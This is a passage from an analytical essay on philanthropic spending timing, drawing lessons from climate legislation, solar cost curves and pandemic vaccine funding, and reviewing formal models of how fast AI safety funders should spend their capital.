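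The defeat may also have made the next attempt harder. Skocpol thinks the campaign provoked and mobilised its opponents. She cites a Pew study in which partisan division grew more over the environment than over any other subject between 1987 and 2012. Mitt Romney, once open to cap and trade, was questioning human responsibility for global warming by the time he won the 2012 Republican nomination.

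Donors also learned little from the defeat. Skocpol found that most groups came away believing that the approach they had always favoured should get the money next time. One report recommended more funding for clean-energy research, and another recommended a fixed share for small local groups. Spending money does produce experience, as advocates of early giving say, but people can disagree for years about what that experience means.

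### The law that came twelve years later

Skocpol suggested in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that the next opening for climate legislation might come in 2017, but Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress that year. The opening came in August 2022, when Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered an estimated $370 billion in climate and energy support over ten years.

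The new law paid companies and households to choose clean energy, mostly through tax credits, and had no carbon cap. This let Democrats use a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. More than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation, according to an insider who wrote to Skocpol. The deciding vote in 2022 belonged to Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, who had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill in a 2010 campaign advertisement.

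The 2007 plan therefore deserves only indirect credit for the 2022 law. Donors kept experts and campaign groups going for twelve years, which probably helped when Democrats needed detailed proposals quickly. But the approach that won was closer to what clean-energy advocates outside the main coalition had wanted in 2010, when two think tanks jointly proposed $25 billion a year in federal spending on clean-energy innovation. Campaigners also disagreed about the lessons of the failure. In 2021, while Congress was still negotiating, Dave Karpf disputed the journalist Matt Yglesias's claim that climate activists had learned the wrong ones.

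In July 2025, less than three years after the 2022 law passed, Congress ended its tax credit for new electric cars and set early deadlines after which new wind and solar projects would get nothing, though it kept support for batteries, nuclear power and carbon capture. Roberts had argued in 2013 that climate policies last when ordinary people benefit from them, as Germans did from payments for renewable power. Many of the factories that the law encouraged were in Republican districts, which may have saved some of the credits, but not those for wind and solar.

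Climate philanthropy kept growing through all of this. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, or about 2.1% of all giving worldwide. Menon and Dooley (2026) call this a record in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. Foundations gave $6 billion of it, and early signs suggest that giving held firm or rose in 2025, according to the Packard Foundation's *In conversation*.

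The $6 billion is about 29 times the 2007 figure, which implies growth of about 22% a year. The true rate is probably lower, because the 2007 survey covered only 28 foundations, mostly American. With n = 1 in the formula for the marginal dollar and no growth in capacity, a donor in 2007 would have needed a 22% return every year to justify waiting. But capacity grew, and the work became more useful because clean energy became cheap. No one has compared what a climate dollar achieved in 2007 and in 2024 by a common standard, so donors can't infer from the growth in giving which year was the better time to give.

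New donors reduced the influence of the first ones. *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* describes how ClimateWorks started as the field's dominant funder and later settled for a smaller role. By then the people it had hoped to lead had other sources of money.

### When early buyers make something cheaper

Solar power is the clearest case of successful early spending, though most of the early money was public. Governments paid for research, the US space programme bought panels for satellites, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid. Philanthropy played a supporting role. California Environmental Associates credits $23 million of donations with helping 23 US states require utilities to buy renewable power.

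Since the 1970s, the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. The table applies that rule to an invented starting price of $5 per watt. A gigawatt is a billion watts.

| Capacity already installed | Price per watt | Cost of one more gigawatt | Price fall it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $5.00 | $5.0 billion | 20% |
| 10 GW | $2.38 | $2.4 billion | 3% |
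| 100 GW | $1.14 | $1.1 billion | 0.3% |
| 1,000 GW | $0.54 | $0.5 billion | 0.03% |

This overstates the advantage of buying early, because the price depends only on the total installed. If everyone else's purchases had stayed the same, one extra gigawatt would have lowered the price at 1,000 GW by 0.03%, whether someone bought it first or last. The early buyer would have paid nine times as much for the same final effect, and the only gain from buying early would have been lower prices for the buyers in between.

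The early purchase does much more if lower prices attract new buyers, whose own purchases lower the price again. Suppose total capacity doubles every two years, whatever its current level. An extra gigawatt bought when the world has only one brings all later solar growth forward by two years. The same gigawatt bought when the world has 1,000 brings it forward by about a day. The real effect was between this case and one where lower prices attract no new buyers, since some buyers would have wanted panels anyway and others came only when panels were cheap.

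The evidence that early spending caused the fall in solar prices is better than for most of the other cases here, because engineers can trace how larger factories and better cells cut costs. The 20% rule alone doesn't prove it, because cheaper panels also increase sales, and silicon prices and advances in electronics also affected panel prices. Germany's guaranteed prices cost its electricity customers far more than any foundation could have paid, so a donor's best chance of influence was to help persuade governments to spend, as the campaigns for state purchasing rules did.

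### Panic and neglect

Public health officials complain of a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut the money once people stop being afraid. After the 2001 anthrax attacks, the US government gave states and cities about $940 million in 2002 to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the same programme had shrunk to about $675 million, without adjusting for inflation.

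Early research can be wasted if it isn't followed up. Canadian government scientists had an experimental Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys by 2005, but large human trials began only after the 2014 outbreak of a West African epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. The vaccine proved highly effective in 2015, when the epidemic was nearly over. Later money could pay for the trials, but it couldn't undo the ten-year delay.

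A few private donors funded pandemic preparedness in the years before COVID-19. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017. In October 2019 the centre helped run an exercise in which officials and executives responded to an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. Many of the problems in the exercise later occurred in the real pandemic, but the outbreak started within weeks, and hardly anyone had time to act on the exercise's recommendations. Accurate forecasts by grantees are weak evidence that their funding changed anything.

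### What CEPI had ready

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that companies have little reason to work on, was founded in response to the panic over Ebola. Its founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum, according to Wellcome's *CEPI can develop new vaccines to fight epidemics*. It launched at Davos in January 2017 with about $460 million, of which Gates and Wellcome had promised $200 million. Three years later it had raised just over $750 million of its $1 billion target.

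On 23 January 2020, 16 days after scientists identified the new coronavirus, CEPI (2020) announced three vaccine programmes against it. Two extended work that CEPI already supported. The American company Inovio had signed a deal worth up to $56 million in 2018 for vaccines against Lassa fever and MERS, which is caused by a related coronavirus. It now got up to $9 million more (Inovio, 2020). The University of Queensland had received up to $10.6 million in 2019 for a method of making vaccines quickly against many viruses. The third partner, Moderna, was new to CEPI and was working with the US National Institutes of Health.

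CEPI's existing partners in that announcement did not succeed. Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests, and Inovio's never reached the market. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI had hoped for 16 weeks. But Moderna and its government partners had settled the vaccine's design ten days before CEPI's announcement, and they would almost certainly have found the money for a first batch elsewhere.

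CEPI did better with another early grant, which promised up to $19 million to Oxford University's Jenner Institute and Janssen, mostly to develop a MERS vaccine. Oxford used the same technology for the Covid vaccine it made with AstraZeneca. CEPI also promised Imperial College London up to $8.4 million for a vaccine method that didn't lead to a successful Covid vaccine. In total, CEPI promised these four groups up to $94 million before the pandemic, and one of them produced a widely used vaccine. That is a good return if the grant sped up Oxford's vaccine, although Oxford had been developing its method with public money for years.

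Governments then provided money on a scale that early donors could not. The US alone committed more than $10 billion in 2020 to developing, manufacturing and buying vaccines, and paid for factories to start production before trials had finished. That was more than a larger CEPI budget in 2018 could have covered, though extra billions in 2020 could not have replaced years of research on MERS.

Luck also made CEPI look well timed. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2.5% a year, there was a 7% chance of one arriving in CEPI's first three years. Someone judging the decision to fund it should give more weight to the outbreaks CEPI could expect, such as Lassa and MERS, and to the possibility that it would have had to support its partners for decades.

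### After the emergency

The Covid pandemic suggests that a disaster alone is not enough to open a policy window for preventing the next one. In September 2021, the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning. The plan would have cost about 1.4% of the roughly $4.6 trillion that Congress had provided for the Covid response.

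Congress funded very little of the proposed pandemic plan. Democrats cut the down payment for it during negotiations over a large spending bill, which then collapsed. The Inflation Reduction Act, which replaced that bill, contained climate money but no pandemic plan. In 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years and did not get that either. Congress did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022. International donors were also losing interest, and at a summit in March 2022 CEPI raised about $1.5 billion towards a target of $3.5 billion.

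Philanthropists did try to use the window. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was the main backer of Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress for the preparedness money. A campaign committee he funded also spent more than $10 million on one Democratic congressional primary in Oregon, which its candidate lost. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and most of the money for this work disappeared. The lobbying may have come too late, since the budget fight had begun before the group had many allies, but it is just as plausible that no lobbying would have saved the plan once voters were tired of Covid.

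Government funding has since fallen further. In August 2025 the US health department began closing 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes. Private giving is rising. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. The rise is part of the foundation's wider expansion and doesn't follow any recent outbreak.

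A donor who gives while governments are cutting has less competition and can hire the people those governments have let go. With n = 1 in the formula, the marginal dollar doubles in value if total spending halves while the laboratories still exist. Laboratories don't stay open long without money, though, so this advantage is greatest soon after the cuts.

### Does any of this apply to AI safety?

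Climate donors had time for a second attempt. The 2022 law passed twelve years after the 2010 bill failed, and health reformers waited sixteen years after their defeat in 1994. Ord's median date for transformative AI is also twelve years away. If AI safety advocates lost a major federal fight now and had to wait as long as climate donors did, his estimate implies about an even chance that transformative AI would arrive before their next attempt. State laws have moved much faster. California passed SB 53 only a year after the veto of SB 1047, so the climate timetable may be a poor guide to lawmaking outside Congress.

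The procedure that saved climate legislation probably won't help either. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but they may contain only tax and spending measures. Congress could fund AI safety research that way, but it almost certainly couldn't require AI companies to undergo audits.

Climate policy also shows how quickly bipartisan support can vanish. Republicans had a presidential nominee who favoured cap and trade, and less than two years later their senators unanimously opposed it. AI safety bills still have Republican sponsors, and a donor who thinks that won't last has a reason to fund work on those bills now. Skocpol's counterargument is that a failed push can harden the opposition. Donors can reduce that risk by funding efforts to build support in Republican states before the vote, which the climate partnership mostly didn't do.

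Opponents in a policy fight also react to the other side's success. Pooley recalls that the oil industry stayed out of the fight until the summer of 2009, after the House had passed the bill. In the contest model, if each side spends $50 million, the reformers have a 50% chance of winning. If opponents then raise their spending to $200 million, that chance falls to 20%, and an extra dollar from the reformers raises it by about a third less than before. Most of the AI industry's money is not yet in politics, so a donor who estimates the value of lobbying from opponents' current spending will probably overestimate it.

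Companies in a reform coalition can also protect themselves in ways that nonprofits can't. Skocpol observes that a company could help negotiate the climate bill while belonging to trade associations that might lobby against it. The environmental groups had to stand by what they had agreed to, and they conceded more and more. Safety groups that negotiate a joint position with AI companies could face the same problem, though AI companies are more openly divided. Anthropic's leaders and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides in the midterms.

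The source of the donors' money is a bigger difference. More coal plants in China did not make the Hewlett and Packard foundations much richer, whereas faster AI progress makes many AI safety donors richer just when there is less time to use the money. Guarding Against Pandemics lost its main donor when FTX collapsed, and many AI safety groups could lose theirs at once if AI shares crashed.

Solar power is the weakest analogy because nothing in AI safety has a price that falls reliably with every sale. Something similar might happen if early grants made a safety method, such as software that monitors AI agents, cheap enough for companies to adopt, and wider use then made it cheaper still. No one has measured such an effect. AI companies would also have to want the method once it was cheap, whereas solar panels found buyers as soon as their electricity could compete on price.

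The vaccine history is more useful. CEPI paid for methods and teams that could respond to many viruses, because it didn't know which one would come. AI donors don't know what the next serious incident will look like either, so the closest equivalent is general skill at testing models and investigating accidents. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, and Coefficient Giving already lists specialised outside auditing among the projects it has nobody to run. If Congress passes the requirement before anyone has trained the auditors, companies will have to hire whoever is available. Three of CEPI's four early bets failed, so a donor who pays to train auditors now should probably back several groups and expect most of them to disappoint.

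The failure of the 2021 plan is a warning to donors who are saving money for the aftermath of an AI disaster. Covid killed millions of people, and Congress still declined to spend much on preventing the next pandemic. The public may demand action after an AI accident too, but governments could spend most of the money on repairing the damage.

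## What do formal models of spending over time conclude?

Donors can't find out what the same money would have achieved in a different year, but they can write down how they think money reduces risk and calculate which spending schedule works best. The recommendations of the published models for AI safety range from spending nothing for fifty years to spending 35% of funders' money every year. Most of this difference comes from a few assumptions.

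### One funder, two kinds of spending

Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the most detailed of these models in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, goes well. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. Each year, the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over how companies build AGI, or keep the money invested.

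Three equations describe how money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year, where x is spending on research and y is spending on influence:

- **change in M = r × M − x − y**
- **change in R = x^a × R^b − u × R**
- **change in I = w × y^c × I^d − v × I**

The exponents a and c give spending diminishing returns. With a at 0.3, doubling research spending yields 23% more research that year. The exponents b and d set how much a larger stock of research or influence raises or lowers the cost of the next unit. Research goes out of date at rate u, and influence fades at rate v as contacts move on or companies fall behind. The factor w falls as more people compete for influence. Cook guessed that a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much influence as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2% as much.

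| Input | Cook's guess | His 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Yearly growth of money (r) | 20%, falling to 8.5% | 5–40%, falling to 3–15% |
| Research exponent (a) | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Influence exponent (c) | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Effect of existing research (b) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence (d) | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Yearly decay of research (u) | 3% | 1–20% |
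| Yearly decay of influence (v) | 25% | 15–300% |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5–5% |

The full model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits that he spent only five minutes on some of them.

Research and influence combine into one measure of preparedness, S, where g is the weight on research:

**S = (g × R^0.3 + (1 − g) × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)**

The exponent of 0.3 means that more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

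**Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − T)))**

where T is the preparedness needed for an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises. This is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle. A unit adds 2.8 times as much when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 10%. The funder chooses x and y for every year to maximise the average of Q over all possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is. The discount rate allows for other disasters that would make the work useless.

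### How fast the funder should spend

The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, with a column for each median AGI date. If AGI had arrived immediately, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
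| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because Cook and Corlouer report different figures in different places. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, and concluded that funders should spend at least 5%, and up to 35% in some cases. On $4 billion, the recommended rates come to $200 million to $1.4 billion a year.

The best schedule generally raised the chance of success by 5 to 15% compared with spending only the investment gains. The improvement over spending 4% of capital every year ranged from 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median to 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median. These gains are relative, so a 10% improvement on a 32% chance of success is about three percentage points.

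Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting capital, which shows how quickly extra money loses value in their model:

| Starting capital | Chance of success | Gain per extra $1 billion since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | 9% | |
| $2 billion | 22% | 7.9 points |
| $4 billion | 32% | 4.9 points |
| $6 billion | 39% | 3.5 points |
| $40 billion | 67% | 0.8 points |

By this table, getting the schedule right is worth a little less than an extra $1 billion.

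The $4 billion figure was out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer published on 24 October 2022 and had started from about $32 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that, and his company FTX collapsed in November. If 15% of the remaining wealth was for AI safety, the field had about $2.3 billion, which lowers the chance of success in the model to about 23%. A funder who had spent faster before the collapse would have lost less, but the main model leaves out this benefit because it doesn't include crashes.

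### What happens to the marginal dollar

In the simple formula for the marginal dollar, Cook's exponents imply n = 0.7 for research and 0.8 for influence. But his model leaves out K, the field's absorptive capacity, so if research spending triples, the next dollar does 46% as much as before, no matter how many organisations have grown in the meantime. Cook and Corlouer list this as a limitation. They thought returns were probably steeply diminishing in 2022 because grantmakers could not find or check enough projects, and that this could improve.

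On the best schedule, the funder can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. With a 20% annual return, this means the good done by the marginal dollar must fall by a sixth each year. If it falls faster, the funder should spend more now.

A simple calculation shows how AI timelines affect the spending schedule. It assumes that research stays useful until AGI arrives, that each unit of research adds equally to the chance of success, and that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year. With a 20% return and n = 0.7, spending should grow by about 30% a year if that chance is zero and by 12% a year if it is 10%. If it is above 17%, spending should start high and shrink each year.

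The S-shaped curve complicates this. In the hard case, the funder begins on the flat part, where money does little. If AGI is probably decades away, the funder does better to let the money grow until it can buy enough preparedness to reach the steep part. A funder with far more money can start spending toward the steep part immediately, so richer funders should spend a larger share of their capital. Slower investment growth lowered the best spending rate, which is odd because lower returns weaken the case for saving. This is probably because lower returns also leave the funder poorer.

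A higher discount rate and weaker diminishing returns both favoured spending sooner. Treating research and influence as poor substitutes did too, because the field had less influence than research and needed to catch up. Spending also sped up whether earlier research made later research cheaper or more expensive. The first result was expected, but Cook and Corlouer could not explain the second.

The model leaves out research by universities and companies, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities and companies will do most of the work anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends.

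### The warning period

Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm", a short warning that AGI is about to arrive, during which the funder can spend some of its remaining money. When the funder spent 10% of the money over six months, the chance of success was 36% higher than without a warning. When it spent 20% over a year, the chance was 56% higher. Unexpectedly, the possibility of a warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

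A researcher who had studied the same problem commented that the value of last-minute spending wrongly depended on the unit of money. Cook expected rushed research to have steeper diminishing returns, so he cut the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05. Suppose the funder spends $200 million a year. Measured in millions, 200^0.3 is 4.9 and 200^0.05 is 1.3, so rushed spending achieves about a quarter as much as ordinary spending. Measured in billions, 0.2^0.3 is 0.62 and 0.2^0.05 is 0.92, so rushed spending achieves about 50% more. The commenter thought the general approach was sound for someone who controlled the whole budget, but that mistakes of this size made the numerical conclusions unreliable.

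Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after a warning. He had also measured money in millions, which kept the smaller exponent from having the reverse of its intended effect. He expected a later version to use the same exponent throughout and multiply the result by a constant, which would solve the problem. By his account, this particular error does not affect the range of 5 to 35%, but the gains of 36% and 56% still depend on an arbitrary unit. He also said that if good last-minute opportunities are plentiful, the main results probably overstate how fast to spend, which is the opposite of what the model had found.

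In November 2022, at a commenter's suggestion, Cook tested the advice another way. He drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he thought plausible, let investments lose value in some runs, and looked for a spending rule that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These runs allowed for a warning but kept the same returns before and after it. Although there were only a few of them, they are probably a better guide than the 35%, which depends on one particular combination of guesses being right.

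### What is it worth to know when AGI will arrive?

A funder with the wrong AI timelines will follow the wrong spending schedule. To measure the effect of this mistake, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium forecast, from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median of 2039. He found the best schedule for each forecast, then calculated how each schedule would do if the other forecast were right.

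| Forecast that is right | Chance of success with the short-timeline schedule | Chance of success with the medium-timeline schedule | Gain from switching to the right schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 21.3% | 17.8% | 20% |
| Medium | 12.7% | 17.2% | 35% |

Cook's summary gives a 40% gain for a funder who switches from medium to short timelines and a 20% gain for the reverse. These two figures are probably swapped, because his worked figures show a larger gain for switching from short to medium timelines, and his analysis finds the largest gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines. A funder who wrongly expects AGI soon spends money that could have grown for years, and can't get it back.

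These gains apply only to someone who goes from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other. Changing one's confidence by less than ten percentage points, or moving from 40% to 60%, gained almost nothing. Cook also thought funders in 2022 were spending too little under either forecast, so a more accurate forecast would not have changed his advice to spend more.

Forethought points out that a donor should consider how much money can change in each scenario, as well as how likely the scenario is. Someone who expects AGI soon might still save for the less likely case in which it comes late, if little can be done in time for the early one. Cook and Corlouer found that this was seldom the best plan. It was best only when the chance of success was low now but rose steeply after decades of preparation, the discount rate was low, and influence either stayed affordable or did not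 matter much.

### Two simpler models

An earlier model on the Effective Altruism Forum produced much lower spending rates. In it, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research, and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an uncertain date, and making it safe takes an uncertain amount of research. Humanity goes extinct unless the donors have funded enough research by then. If it survives, they can use whatever money is left.

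If the median date for AGI is 2050, the donors should spend little until AGI is a few decades away, then about 3% of their capital a year. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

This model assumes that donors can turn any sum into research instantly, without crowding, so they lose nothing by leaving the work until late. They also value the money left over after AGI, which gives them another reason to save. One commenter objected that leftover money hardly matters compared with whether humanity survives. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and donors in that version spent much more each decade, sometimes everything at once. The ceiling of 5% a year therefore comes mostly from valuing leftover money, but shorter timelines led to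 faster spending in both versions.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, worked out a rule for his own donations. He had put money from a technology start-up into a donor-advised fund and thought it might be most of what he would ever give. Early gifts can compound, while later gifts benefit from better information, and he did not know which mattered more. He therefore decided to give an equal amount every year until AI transforms the world.

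Dickens doesn't know how many years there will be before the change. If it comes in five years, he should give 20% of his starting wealth a year, and if it comes in ten, 10%. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he applies one rule to each half of the money, which means giving 15% of the starting total a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. In general, the share to give in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every year t from T onwards, where p(t) is the chance that the change comes in year t. With a median of seven years, he should give about 20% in the first year and less in each later one. He advises repeating the calculation every year.

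If the change comes after five years in his example, a quarter of the money is still in the fund, which is the drawback of holding money back in case the wait is longer. Dickens assumes that it is good to spread gifts out and does not derive this from how the value of a dollar changes. He also leaves out investment returns. A commenter thought specialised AI funds might plausibly return 50–100% a year. Dickens replied that he usually assumes 5% after inflation, because shares that have done very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. At 5% his results would barely change, and at 50% or more he would need a different model.

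### Does money stop mattering when AGI arrives?

All of Cook's schedules depend on the assumption that money has no use once AGI has arrived and the outcome is settled. MacAskill and Davidson reject this and expect much higher returns than Cook does. If the 10- to 100-fold gain that Forethought describes took seven years, the annual return would be 39–93%, compared with Cook's 20%. Cook and Corlouer tested only lower growth rates, so their results offer little guidance to a donor who expects such returns.

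This disagreement about the end date explains much of the gap between the published recommendations. MacAskill's estimate of 5% of a large donor's budget by the end of 2029 is about 1.5% a year, lower than any rate in Cook and Corlouer's table. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* proposes 30–50% instead, or about 9–15% a year, which is near the middle of the table's range.

The timing of work within an intelligence explosion may matter too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models how one AI company should divide its computing between stronger models, safety research and customers during an 18-month takeoff. In the model, danger builds up each month and safety knowledge reduces all the danger still to come, so the company should do more of its safety research early. In a scenario with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, shifting computing from customers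 to early safety research cuts the risk to 51%.

That figure comes from assumed risks, and Gan studies computing, not donations. Safety learning in the model also depends on the share of computing that goes to safety rather than the amount, so early research takes little computing. Still, if the risk builds up gradually, a donor who saves for the intelligence explosion would want to spend most of the savings as the explosion begins. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves this out, because in it only preparedness on the day AGI arrives affects the outcome.

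### What 2026 changes

In October 2022, a 2030 median for AGI was about seven years away. Dickens used a seven-year median in May 2026, so the 2030 column, with rates of 25–35% a year, now best matches his timelines. Ord's median is about twelve years away, which puts the best rate between those in the 2030 and 2040 columns.

We can't easily tell whether funders spend that much, because nobody knows how much capital is meant for AI safety. If the total is about $5–7 billion, the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is 25–35% of it. But if 15% of the pledges by Anthropic's founders and employees, including the company's match, eventually went to AI safety, those pledges alone would provide about $28 billion, and $1.8 billion would be only about 6% of that. Funders as a group would then be spending more slowly than this model recommends, though the new donors can't yet sell most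 of their shares.

New donors are also hard to fit into the model, because it assumes that money grows only in proportion to the existing stock. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady inflow from new funders and doubted that it would change the advice much. The Anthropic money might change it more, because it could be several times larger than everything the field had before.

Influence has probably become more expensive since 2022, because AI companies and investors now spend heavily on politics. In Cook's model, this price increase favours buying influence early. But the price in the model depends only on competition and how much influence the field already has, so the model can't represent Congress suddenly becoming willing to act.

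### One donor among many

Cook and Corlouer's recommended percentages are for all funders combined, so they don't apply directly to a small donor. If the field should spend 12% of its capital this year and is spending 3%, a donor with $20,000 does the most good by giving all of it now. The only benefit of spreading out a gift that small is to hedge against being wrong.

The researcher who found the problem with units also pointed out that a donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which makes timing a game between donors. The researcher had modelled it that way and reached different conclusions. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal, so treating them as one is reasonable. That may have been fair when two foundations dominated the field, but it fits less well now that many new donors are arriving, some of whom will give to other causes.

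A small donor can still use Cook's research exponent to set a threshold. The table shows how much crowding (spending relative to capacity) can rise over the next year before waiting becomes worse than giving now, assuming n = 0.7 and no change in the usefulness or price of work. A negative figure means crowding must fall by at least that much for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Donor's yearly return | 5% chance that next year is too late | 10% chance | 20% chance |
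|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | −8% | −22% |
| 20% | +21% | +12% | −6% |
| 50% | +66% | +54% | +30% |

If these chances stay the same every year, they correspond to medians of about 14, 7 and 3 years. Total funding rose 3.2-fold between 2025 and 2026, so if capacity doubled, crowding rose by 60%. Of the donors in the table, only the one who earned 50% and had the longest timelines would have done better by waiting.
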